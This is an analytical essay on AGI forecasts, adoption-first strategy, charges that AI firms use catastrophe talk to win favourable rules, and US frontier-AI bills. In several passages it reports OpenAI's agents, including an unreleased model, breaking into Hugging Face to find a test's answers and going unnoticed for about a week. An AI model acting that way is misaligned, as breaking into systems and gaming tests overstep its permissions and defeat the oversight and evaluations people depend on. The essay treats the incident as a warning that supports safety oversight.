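The *Foreign Affairs* article described imminent superintelligence as unlikely. It argued that the best models of 2025 still had many of the same faults as those of 2022, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory, and that GPT-5 had looked like a normal advance. Its more durable argument is that even a transformative AI would change a country only as fast as people adopted it.

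They take electricity as their example. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. Nobody captured the world market along the way or stopped others from inventing. The combustion engine has a similar history. Nicholas Otto invented it in Germany in 1876, but perhaps the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in manufacturing. If AI follows this pattern, the country that builds the best model may not gain the most from it, and competition with China is more likely to last a generation than a few years.

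China, they argue, already behaves as if this were true. It is spreading robots through its economy faster than the United States, and its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread AI adoption in particular industries by 2027. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) paired the essay with a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that China was "nanoseconds behind" on AI. Huang wants to sell chips in China, so he too has an interest in what he claims.

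The paper recommends that Washington train public employees of all kinds to use AI and warn them about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. It calls for the government to spend billions of dollars over the next few years modernizing its data and computing, especially at the Pentagon. It also recommends more support for the National AI Research Resource, which would give university researchers the computing power and tools that only large companies now have. Government use of AI would then reassure private firms and create demand for practical products.

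To show that adoption needs help, the essay cites estimates that more than four in five AI projects fail, surveys in which 88 percent of trial projects never went into regular use, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2027 companies will scrap 40 percent of their "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little oversight. It attributes these failures to poor integration and badly chosen problems. But the figures would look much the same if the models had not been good enough to deploy. In that case the solution would be better models, which is a reason to care about frontier models.

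The choice between adoption and AGI is also less stark than the essay's title suggests. The essay says that officials needn't stop thinking about AGI, and that money for chips, research and power stations serves both aims. Washington can train its civil servants while private companies pay for the race. The two approaches conflict mainly over costly measures that only a race could justify, such as a new Manhattan Project, and over how senior officials spend their time.

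Eric Schmidt, who once defended data centres by arguing that AGI might solve climate change, moved towards this position in 2025. Early that summer he said that AI was underhyped. Later he and Selina Xu wrote a *New York Times* op-ed arguing, in the words of the newsletter post *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, that "we should stop obsessing over AGI".

### How sure can a sceptic be?

Most of these analysts allow that they could be wrong about dates, but Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and war at Georgia Tech, does not. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, written for Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". Part of this confidence comes from how Lindsay defines AGI. Lindsay complains that definitions are "all over the map" and then chooses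 a single system that exceeds human cognition in all areas, which is much more demanding than the definition in OpenAI's charter.

Lindsay's main reason is that computers, as the philosopher John Haugeland put it in 1979, "don't give a damn". They have no stake in the world and can't make moral or institutional commitments. Military planners describe decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can now observe, weapons can act, and AI can fill in missing data, but humans still make the judgements that guide the loop, about what the goals are and what is worth dying for.

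That is a good reason to doubt that any general will hand a war over to a machine, but a weaker reason to think that machines can't outdo people at most cognitive work, because it is far from clear that the work requires caring. OpenAI's agents had no obvious stake in anything when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

Lindsay also accuses believers in AGI of contradicting themselves. Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and others, describes AI as the key to world order on one page and as a destabilizing force on another. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and Lindsay suggests that this is why AGI can seem to justify any policy. But people can fear several incompatible outcomes without contradicting themselves. One of the passages Lindsay quotes presents loss of control and domination by a single victor as alternatives, joined by "either"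 and "or".

Lindsay is more persuasive about who gains from the fear. AI Now mostly lists AI companies and their investors as beneficiaries. He adds defence contractors and the military offices that buy from them, who can point to the prospect of China or Russia winning the race. He compares this to warnings about catastrophic cyberwar, which drew attention away from the more common problem of espionage.

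Most of the dangers he would focus on instead of AGI would remain even if it arrived. Leaders might trust their AI too much and end up in a long war that it fails to win. Such overconfidence could be a bigger problem with a very capable system than with a poor one. Officers who let machines do their reading and writing might lose the ability to think a plan through. A crash in AI investment could set off a financial crisis while China is completing its preparations for Taiwan, which worries him more than an intelligence explosion.

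Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, had made a narrower claim in August 2024 for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The article criticized "Situational Awareness", a 165-page manuscript in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted AGI by 2027 and a decisive military advantage for whichever country reached superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on the same thesis. He based the forecast on the progress of OpenAI's models, which he wrote had gone in four years from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). He argued that a similar increase in computing power should produce something like a top graduate student, and then something more capable.

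Kannegieter objected that people and models shouldn't be measured on the same scale. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but it also invented court cases. Its accuracy at arithmetic never passed 10 percent on numbers of five or more digits. On a set of abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning without language, the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent. Analysts thought good public training data might run out around 2028. Aschenbrenner had mentioned hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, only once.

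Kannegieter's conclusion that language models can't reason has held up poorly. Less than two years later, as Scanlon and Egan note, an AI model helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Kannegieter's point about expertise seems stronger. Much of what skilled people know has never been written down, and some of them, such as master chefs, couldn't write it down if they tried. A model can't learn that knowledge from the internet, though it might learn it in other ways.

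Of these critics, Kannegieter gives the policy advice that depends most on when AGI arrives. He didn't dispute Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI, nor that AGI could be dangerous and the world was unprepared for it. He argued that an extra ten years, which would still be faster than surveyed researchers expected on average, would give scientists time to work on safety and governments time to build trust. Drastic measures such as nationalizing the labs, keeping foreign researchers out or banning some large models would then do more harm than good. But he also wrote that such moves "might be necessary" if AGI were only three years away, so someone who now expects it by 2028 could read his article as a case for emergency measures.

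### The "singularity delusion" and the planners' reply

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book about DeepMind, makes the argument that depends least on when AGI arrives. In the council's June 2026 interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he begins with the case for reaching AGI before anyone else. According to this case, once a model can write all the code for its successor, and that successor can do the same, the leader's power "goes vertical" and nobody ever catches up. He thinks people at Anthropic hold this view particularly strongly.

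Mallaby accepts that the models will be powerful. He says that Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities, could bring down modern capitalism if it got loose. But he calls it a delusion to think that a model on a lab's own server wins the race. Any organization that adopts AI will argue internally about how to do it. A company may need its customers to agree to the use of their data, and someone has to be liable if things go wrong. Running a model across a whole economy also takes data centres and electricity, however intelligent the model is.

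Mallaby applies the same reasoning to jobs. Amodei had said that AI would disrupt half of all entry-level jobs within five years, while two economists on a panel that Mallaby chaired, Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs and Natasha Sarin of Yale, each expected unemployment of about 4.5 percent in three years. Mallaby presents these forecasts as a range from 5 to 50 percent, but the figures measure different things. Unemployment could stay modest even if AI disrupted half of entry-level jobs, provided most of the people affected found other work.

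People who want governments to plan for AGI have a good reply, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents as one side of a dispute over how fast AI will spread. Unlike electricity, which couldn't install itself, a system as capable as a skilled worker could learn on the job, adapt to the organization that hired it and remove obstacles to its own use, so the history of earlier inventions may be a poor guide. Even partial automation of mental work could speed up further adoption. The doubters cite a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent slower with AI tools although they believed they had been 20 percent faster. The planners answer that such measurements are of little use in predicting what happens after AGI. That is a fair point, but it also means that present data can't support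 their side.

The reply is stronger for uses that hardly depend on adoption. A lab that uses its model to build the next one doesn't need other firms' permission and faces few of the liability questions that hold up a bank. Criminals don't wait for legal approval either. So the frictions Mallaby describes would slow the spread of benefits through the economy much more than they would slow AI research or cyberattacks, where a lead might matter most to a ministry of defence.

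Mallaby estimates that China is about eight months behind, and allows for twelve or fifteen if the gap grows. A government that bets on reaching AGI first is assuming that the leader could make a lead of months permanent before a rival gets a similar system and before shortages of chips and power slow progress. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it, and it is a much stronger assumption than that AGI is near.

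Adoption-first is therefore a sensible plan for economic growth but an incomplete one for security. Mallaby's own recommendations seem to reflect this. Although he coined "singularity delusion", he wants tighter control of frontier AI than Washington has imposed. He proposes a federal authority to run compulsory tests on the most advanced models before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration tests medicines. He would also ease some of the limits on chip exports to China in exchange for a joint agreement to keep dangerous models from spreading to criminals and terrorists.

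### Several views under one roof

Carnegie prints a notice under O'Shaughnessy's article that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the author's own. Readers easily forget this when a headline attributes a dismissal of AGI to a think tank. Mallaby mentions respected colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations who expect America's lead over China to grow. Perry World House published Lindsay's near-zero estimate in November 2025. It also hosts *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection from that September about a race in which Lindsay thinks there is nothing to win.

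CNAS has published almost every position in the dispute. Four months after the advice to stop obsessing, it posted The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which agrees that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible but concludes that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes. On July 18, 2026, it posted an extract from Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) that flatly states that "AI can't replicate actual thought". Nine days later it posted Scanlon and Egan's "warning shot" commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, which credits OpenAI's models with sophisticated reasoning over many steps.

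Scanlon and Egan make their case without claiming that AGI is near. They worry that companies can't reliably control the models they already have. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased system more capable than anything OpenAI had put on the market, and OpenAI apparently took about a week to realize that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. No government body oversees such internal models. Scanlon and Egan want Washington to extend its review of new models to them and to make companies report serious incidents. They also want far more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of technical expertise on advanced AI, which now gets roughly $10 million a year.

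This is a problem for a strategy that concentrates on adoption. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the unreleased model, so a government that tracked only the spread of AI through offices and factories would have missed it. But the break-in is not an argument for racing. Scanlon and Egan warn that companies in a race may invest too little in slow alignment work, and they want the government to bring the companies together on the problem and reassure them that antitrust law allows it.

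A month later, CNAS took a third approach in *Superpowers and AGI*, which asks what would follow if AGI were imminent or already here, without judging whether or when it will arrive. The report accepts much of the adoption-first case. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would be unworkable. China's approach is mixed, with AGI becoming a higher priority but not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. The report still advises the United States to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from building AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first.

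## The charge that talk of AGI is a bid for favourable rules

Mallaby's proposal for compulsory tests before release resembles what some AI executives have requested. Free-market critics find that suspicious, because a test that a large company passes easily could put a small one out of business. Critics on the left suspect instead that executives talk about AGI so that governments will help them build it and leave their current products unregulated.

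Left-wing and free-market critics both accuse the companies of seeking favourable rules, but they disagree about which rules. We can call the left's accusation the distraction charge and the free-market one the moat charge, since free-market critics often compare licences to a moat around the companies that hold them. The charges could be true of different firms, or of one firm at different times, but they can't both explain the same request.

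### The distraction charge

The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* traces the problem to 2023, when fears of human extinction became central to government discussions of AI and, the institute says, often received more attention than present harms and the enforcement of existing laws. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a related point on the sidelines of Britain's AI Safety Summit, saying that threats "currently causing harm" felt existential to many people.

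The institute also claims that work on extinction risk brought officials closer to the industry. Most of that work was voluntary, and companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped to set the standards that the British and American safety institutes used. By October 2024 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was describing the government as an enabler of the leading AI companies in a contest with China. The administration had first described public computing power for researchers as a counterweight to those companies, but later presented it as a competitiveness project.

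Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, applied the charge to the warnings of September 2026. Setting aside what the executives believed, Lennard called their talk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, wrote a paper whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts" digital governance. That phrase also describes an effect, since an idea can distract a government even if no company deliberately spread it.

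*AGI Hype*, an online forum post, sets out why a company might want talk of AGI to distract governments. The post supposes that governments write rules either for AGI or for today's narrower AI, and that AGI either arrives or doesn't. If AGI arrives, nobody can say how either kind of rule would affect the industry. If it doesn't, rules for narrow AI would limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI would let them profit from ordinary products with few restrictions. So companies do better under AGI rules in the only cases where the effect is clear.

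This argument depends on rules about AGI never coming to apply to the products on sale, and they may do so quickly. Companies have since released many models of the kind the 2023 White House commitments were meant for. A commenter on the post asked whether its author would want the same policies if AGI really were imminent. The author replied that officials shouldn't base their belief in AGI solely on what the companies say, and should weigh research from the whole field before dividing their effort between near and distant risks. Most people who want governments to plan for AGI could agree to that.

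### How a rule can help the company it burdens

Economists distinguish regulatory capture from raising rivals' costs, in which a firm gains from a rule that hurts it because the rule hurts its competitors more. This can happen without capture, since an honest regulator may write such a rule by accident.

Regulation can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, as The Dispatch explains. Suppose a rule requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on audits, lawyers and incident reports. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, and 40 percent for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. If both had been making a profit of 20 percent of revenue, the large company's profit falls from $4 billion to $3.98 billion. The start-up goes from a profit of $10 million to a loss of $10 million, and probably closes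 or sells itself.

The large company is still $20 million worse off, so it needs to gain something from the start-up's closure. If it took over all of the start-up's sales at the same margin, it would earn another $10 million, so it would need more than two such closures to make the rule worth having. But if weaker competition let it raise prices, an increase of just over 0.1 percent on its existing sales would be enough.

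Whether the rule creates a moat depends heavily on who has to comply. If it exempts developers with revenue under $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the large company pays $20 million without gaining a moat.

Rules could also disadvantage developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for OpenAI to meet, because it runs its models on its own servers, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. An exemption for small firms wouldn't solve this. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* describes many smaller developers that rely on freely available models, so they would suffer if a rule kept larger firms from releasing them. Brookings, which is not a free-market group, also says that a licence gives the companies that receive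 it "a golden ticket denied to others".

### What the free-market groups say

The most familiar target of the moat charge is Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which he called for federal licensing of AI. That week the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity replied that licences would hinder competition by imposing large compliance costs and would help China catch up. The group made the accusation in the title of *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*.

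The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI regulation can end up protecting incumbents because lawmakers respond to public anxiety, lack the expertise to write rules, and turn to the companies they mean to regulate. R Street's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the institute's analyst Adam Thierer for the view that incumbents often write the regulation, and calls the result "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". This is regulatory capture in the strict sense, but it doesn't require the companies to exaggerate anything. In its filing on open models, *Policymakers Should Let Open Source Play a Role in the AI Revolution*, the institute says that licensing would "decimate" open-source development and asks governments to regulate harmful uses instead.

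*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a stronger version of the charge. It compares Amodei to the maker of a patented drug who designs an approval process too expensive for generic competitors. It argues that stated concerns about AI safety would be used to obtain similar rules, beginning with restrictions on open models.

The think tanks mostly make a weaker claim than this. They returned to the subject in May 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos alarmed the White House. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove advanced AI safe before release, like a drug. Writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Lyons (2026) objected in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic or OpenAI could absorb the cost much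 more easily than a start-up. Lyons said Altman's request for licensing had surprised economists less than most people, but also wrote, "I do not doubt that Altman's sincerity about AI safety risks is genuine."

AEI's other objection, which has little to do with competition, is that a language model's risks are harder to measure than a drug's. A drug's chemistry is fixed, whereas a model's behaviour varies across an almost unlimited range of uses. Lyons doubts that an official could certify a model as safe if developers can't stop their own models from making things up. Lyons would leave most of the safety work to the companies, with lawsuits to punish those that cause harm, and praised Anthropic for holding Mythos back without being ordered to.

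Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, makes no accusation about motives. Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls the fears about Mythos legitimate. He objects that reviews would take too long (the Federal Aviation Administration needs five to nine years for a new aircraft), that politicians would interfere, and that foreign developers would continue regardless. He predicts that labs would compete through "regulatory positioning" under pre-approval, but he presents this as a consequence of the rules, not the reason anyone proposed them. Like Scanlon and Egan, he wants more money for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

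The libertarian Cato Institute comes closer to charging that AI companies want rules that favour them. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the likely results of government vetting, along with political favouritism and legal uncertainty. But Londoño spends most of the article on favouritism and presents the companies as victims.

AEI, ITIF and Cato all oppose approval before release, but in these three articles none of them claims that the companies are exaggerating what their models can do. Lyons and Castro accept the Mythos warning as true. They object to the remedy, so their articles don't support the claim that AGI is hype.

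### What each charge predicts

If executives talk about AGI to get favourable rules, we should be able to compare what they ask for and what they get with what each charge would lead us to expect.

| | Distraction charge | Moat charge |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ask for | Public money, permits and few duties | Licences or approval before release |
| Binding rules for the most advanced models | Companies welcome them in speeches and resist them in bills | Companies support them, especially if they reach smaller rivals |
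| Open models | Companies don't much care | Companies want tight limits |
| Governments end up with | Light regulation of products already on sale | Rules that only large firms can afford to meet |

Both charges predict that companies will want federal law to override state law (pre-emption). A company that dislikes rules would want to avoid state rules, and a company that wants a licence would rather deal with one regulator than fifty. Support for pre-emption is therefore poor evidence for either charge until we know what federal rule would replace the state ones.

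### From licences to a moratorium

Altman's request for licensing, which Congress didn't grant, fits the moat charge. OpenAI's later lobbying fits the distraction charge. Altman had told the Senate that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later, as the AI Now Institute recounts, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. The moat charge can also explain this lobbying, because a law that binds only the largest companies doesn't keep out small ones.

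Neither charge fits Anthropic as well. It first opposed SB 1047, then told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding, "we are not certain of this". The endorsement was lukewarm, but the bill would have bound Anthropic, and much of the industry was fighting it. Eight Democratic members of Congress urged Newsom to consider the innovation economy, and he vetoed the bill.

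SB 1047 is awkward for AI Now's argument. The bill grew out of the same fear of catastrophe that the institute blames for distracting governments, yet by the institute's own account large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might". AI Now can answer that companies like talk of catastrophe until it becomes a legal duty. That may well be right, but it means the talk also leads to bills that the companies don't want.

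In 2025 the House passed the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Hanna and Bender complained about. *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that the ban would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws as well as new ones. With no federal law to replace them, regulation would have been about as light as it could get. But the ban failed in the Senate, where the Republican Marsha Blackburn led the opposition and warned that Big Tech would "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Concern about present harms prevailed over the argument for winning the AI race, which is not what the distraction charge would lead us to expect.

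The idea of pre-empting state AI laws soon returned. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) reports that Vice President Vance defended pre-emption as a way to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. According to a Hoover Institution paper, an executive order against state AI laws followed in December 2025, and in March 2026 a White House framework urged Congress to set one national standard. Pre-emption would suit a company that wanted light rules, but Vance's argument for it doesn't depend on AGI. Partisan dislike of Californian regulation is enough to explain the policy, without any influence from Altman or Amodei.

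### The order and the export controls

The drug-style review that Hassett described didn't happen. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, said that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The president withdrew an ambitious draft order, according to the Hoover paper, and in June 2026 signed a weaker one. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly forbids officials to treat the order as authority for licensing.

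Amodei thought this didn't go far enough. In an essay that June, he wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had until then sought only measures like transparency laws and chip export controls, because nothing more seemed possible, and that Mythos had changed the situation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a legal power to block dangerous releases. It predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of locking in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

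On the same day, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). A company that wanted light rules wouldn't have attached that condition. Six days earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a bipartisan draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

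Then the government did block a dangerous release by Anthropic. The Commerce Department's export controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable and Mythos. According to Londoño, Anthropic found this impossible to enforce and shut both models down. Another private company had warned about the jailbreak, and the government gave its evidence verbally and published no expert evaluation. Anthropic had to negotiate in private for weeks to have the controls lifted. OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it worse than drug-style licensing, under which regulators would at least publish their reasons and allow appeals.

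These interventions hit the two leading labs while small developers carried on as before, so they didn't protect the leading labs from competition. Still, the episode doesn't tell us much about motives, since Amodei had asked for a power based on independent tests and got one based on a private complaint. The free-market critics also have a point about future interventions, because Anthropic could afford weeks of talks with the White House while its best products were off the market, and a start-up in the same position might have gone bankrupt.

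### A speed limit for the leaders

According to the AI Daily Brief, by August over 1,100 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics immediately called it regulatory capture.

The next month, Amodei (2026) turned the request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledging that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

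The middle step deserves the most suspicion because it involves rivals agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which competition law would prevent in most industries. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Amodei also promises that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but still thought the industry shouldn't police itself.

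Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on how governments write it. If every company may improve its models only at a fixed rate, the company in front stays there. If the limit applies only to the most capable models, competitors can keep catching up until their own models are covered, and the limit burdens the leader most. Altman's and Musk's support for the essay might mean that they shared Amodei's fears or that they wanted Anthropic to slow down. It would be odd for them to support a plan that they thought would lock in Anthropic's lead. Neither version would affect start-ups much, because they aren't training frontier models.

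### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan's draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. One sponsor said it focuses only on the handful of companies building the most advanced models. A tiered rule like this removes most of the advantage in the numerical example above, because the start-up doesn't pay the $20 million.

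OpenAI supports a measure that would require independent audits of AI models, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive company in separate talks on the Senate Commerce Committee. The charge that large AI companies want rules that shut out competitors doesn't explain this support well, since the audits would fall on OpenAI and spare its smaller rivals. Pre-emption may be part of the attraction, because the bill as it stood that autumn would have replaced California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI with a single standard.

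In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer and users, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

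This is close to what the distraction charge predicts, that a company will warn of catastrophe in essays and ask for lenient rules in legislative text. A firm trying to keep rivals out would want nearly the opposite, with strict licences for evaluators and a regulator with wide discretion. Hashim suggests instead that Anthropic was protecting itself after an erratic government had just targeted it. That fits the timing and would account for the court's role in particular. The draft was also stronger than the FRONTIER Act in places, with better provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

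Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill, and one called himself "viscerally angry". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft only put the company's earlier proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz answered that a bill you circulate shows what you're willing to settle for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

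At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself. According to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself and now wants federal law to be a floor that states can build on. That position is much tougher than the October draft. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", which suggests that frightening talk does not reliably win companies the rules they want.

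Other large companies want different rules. *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* (Bolt, 2026) reports that some of the biggest American technology firms urged Washington in August to keep the AI market free and competitive and to support open models. Parekh adds that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Amodei have disagreed all year about open source and China. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so free models help its business, while Anthropic sells access to models it does not release. Both companies' positions fit their commercial interests well enough to justify some cynicism, but those interests also mean that a limit on open models that helped Anthropic would hurt Nvidia.

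Congress has so far given none of them much. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. At the end of November, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, still described federal legislation as largely stalled. Inaction favours companies that want few legal duties, but it also keeps the state laws that OpenAI's and Anthropic's preferred bills would have replaced. The stalemate could end in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Stanton writes that their leaders have joined calls for a bill to address public worries about AI, though the White House may not welcome it.

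## Organizations that plan for AGI within a few years

Several organizations argue that the US government should be ready within a few years for AI systems far more capable than today's. Some of them predict that AGI will arrive that soon. Others use early AGI as a planning assumption, a scenario that policy should prepare for even though it isn't certain. It takes much less evidence to justify preparing for an event than to predict it, so a critic who finds flaws in a forecast may not have answered the organizations that only call for preparation.

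### CFG's answer to the hype charge

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, addressed the charge of hype in its 2025 paper *Beyond the AI Hype*. Before writing it, CFG staff asked colleagues and experts in the EU what they meant by "AI hype" and got different answers. Some meant overpriced start-ups, some meant companies that put the AI label on products that hardly use it, and others meant exaggerated timelines. CFG decided that whether a particular start-up was overpriced mattered little to policymakers, so it asked whether AI deserves the attention and money it receives. In its view, AI would deserve them if it were already changing society a great deal or if there were a plausible case that it soon would.

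CFG's measure is transformative AI, which it defines as AI that brings "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". This differs from AGI. A system that found new drugs every week but couldn't do everyday planning might transform medicine without being general. A general system might not transform anything if its makers didn't let anyone use it. Evidence that AI will soon be transformative is therefore only indirect evidence that AGI is near.

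In the FAQ version of *Beyond the AI hype*, written for policymakers and their staff, CFG answers six sceptical arguments. It concedes much of the financial one. Investors valued OpenAI at about 46 times its revenue, against about 12 times for software companies, and some AI start-ups reached 150 times. CFG replies that the leading providers, unlike many dot-com companies, have a lot of paying customers. Microsoft's AI revenue passed $10 billion in 2024, and OpenAI expected $3.7 billion. CFG estimates that models of the GPT-4 family had earned about $3.4 billion and cost roughly $100 million to train, although it admits that this leaves out the cost of running them and that OpenAI as a whole was spending more than it took in. The figures show that people will pay for current products, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is worthless, but they are weak evidence about AGI because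 a product can earn billions without leading to anything more general.

Another objection is that AI is only getting better at taking tests. CFG agrees that companies can tailor models to benchmarks and that GPT-4 had probably been trained on some of the exam questions it did so well on. It puts more weight on comparisons with professionals. In one experiment, doctors diagnosing patients from written case reports averaged 74 percent without help and 76 percent with ChatGPT, while ChatGPT alone averaged 90 percent. This is decent evidence of ChatGPT's ability, at least on written cases. It also supports the think tanks that emphasize adoption, since access to ChatGPT raised the doctors' average by only two points.

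CFG's response to people who point out that AI still makes silly mistakes is that a model's best abilities matter more than its worst, because users can choose where to apply it. Mistakes were also becoming rarer on some tests. When asked to summarize a document, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made things up 3.5 percent of the time in late 2023, and a newer OpenAI model did so 0.8 percent of the time in early 2025, though CFG notes that more open-ended tests showed no clear improvement. Focusing on a model's best abilities makes sense for judging whether AI can transform a particular field, as it has transformed the prediction of protein structures, but less sense for AGI, because the weak spots are what keep an impressive system from being a general one. CFG's *The geopolitics of AGI* describes the same unevenness as a "jagged frontier", with systems that win medals at mathematics olympiads but can't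 reliably fold laundry.

CFG answers people who remember the metaverse and other failed booms by arguing that AI, unlike virtual reality, can speed up its own development. In 2025 the evidence for this was mixed, and CFG reported it fairly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored up to four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the humans were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. But METR had found that the length of task an agent could handle was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, agents would go from two-hour tasks to 32-hour ones in four doublings, or a little over two years. This estimate is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it shows how someone could see agents lose badly to people on long tasks and still expect them to catch up within a few years.

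By November 2026 the objection was weaker. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. That difficulty makes forecasts less certain, but it also means that a government that waits for a clear measurement before preparing may wait too long.

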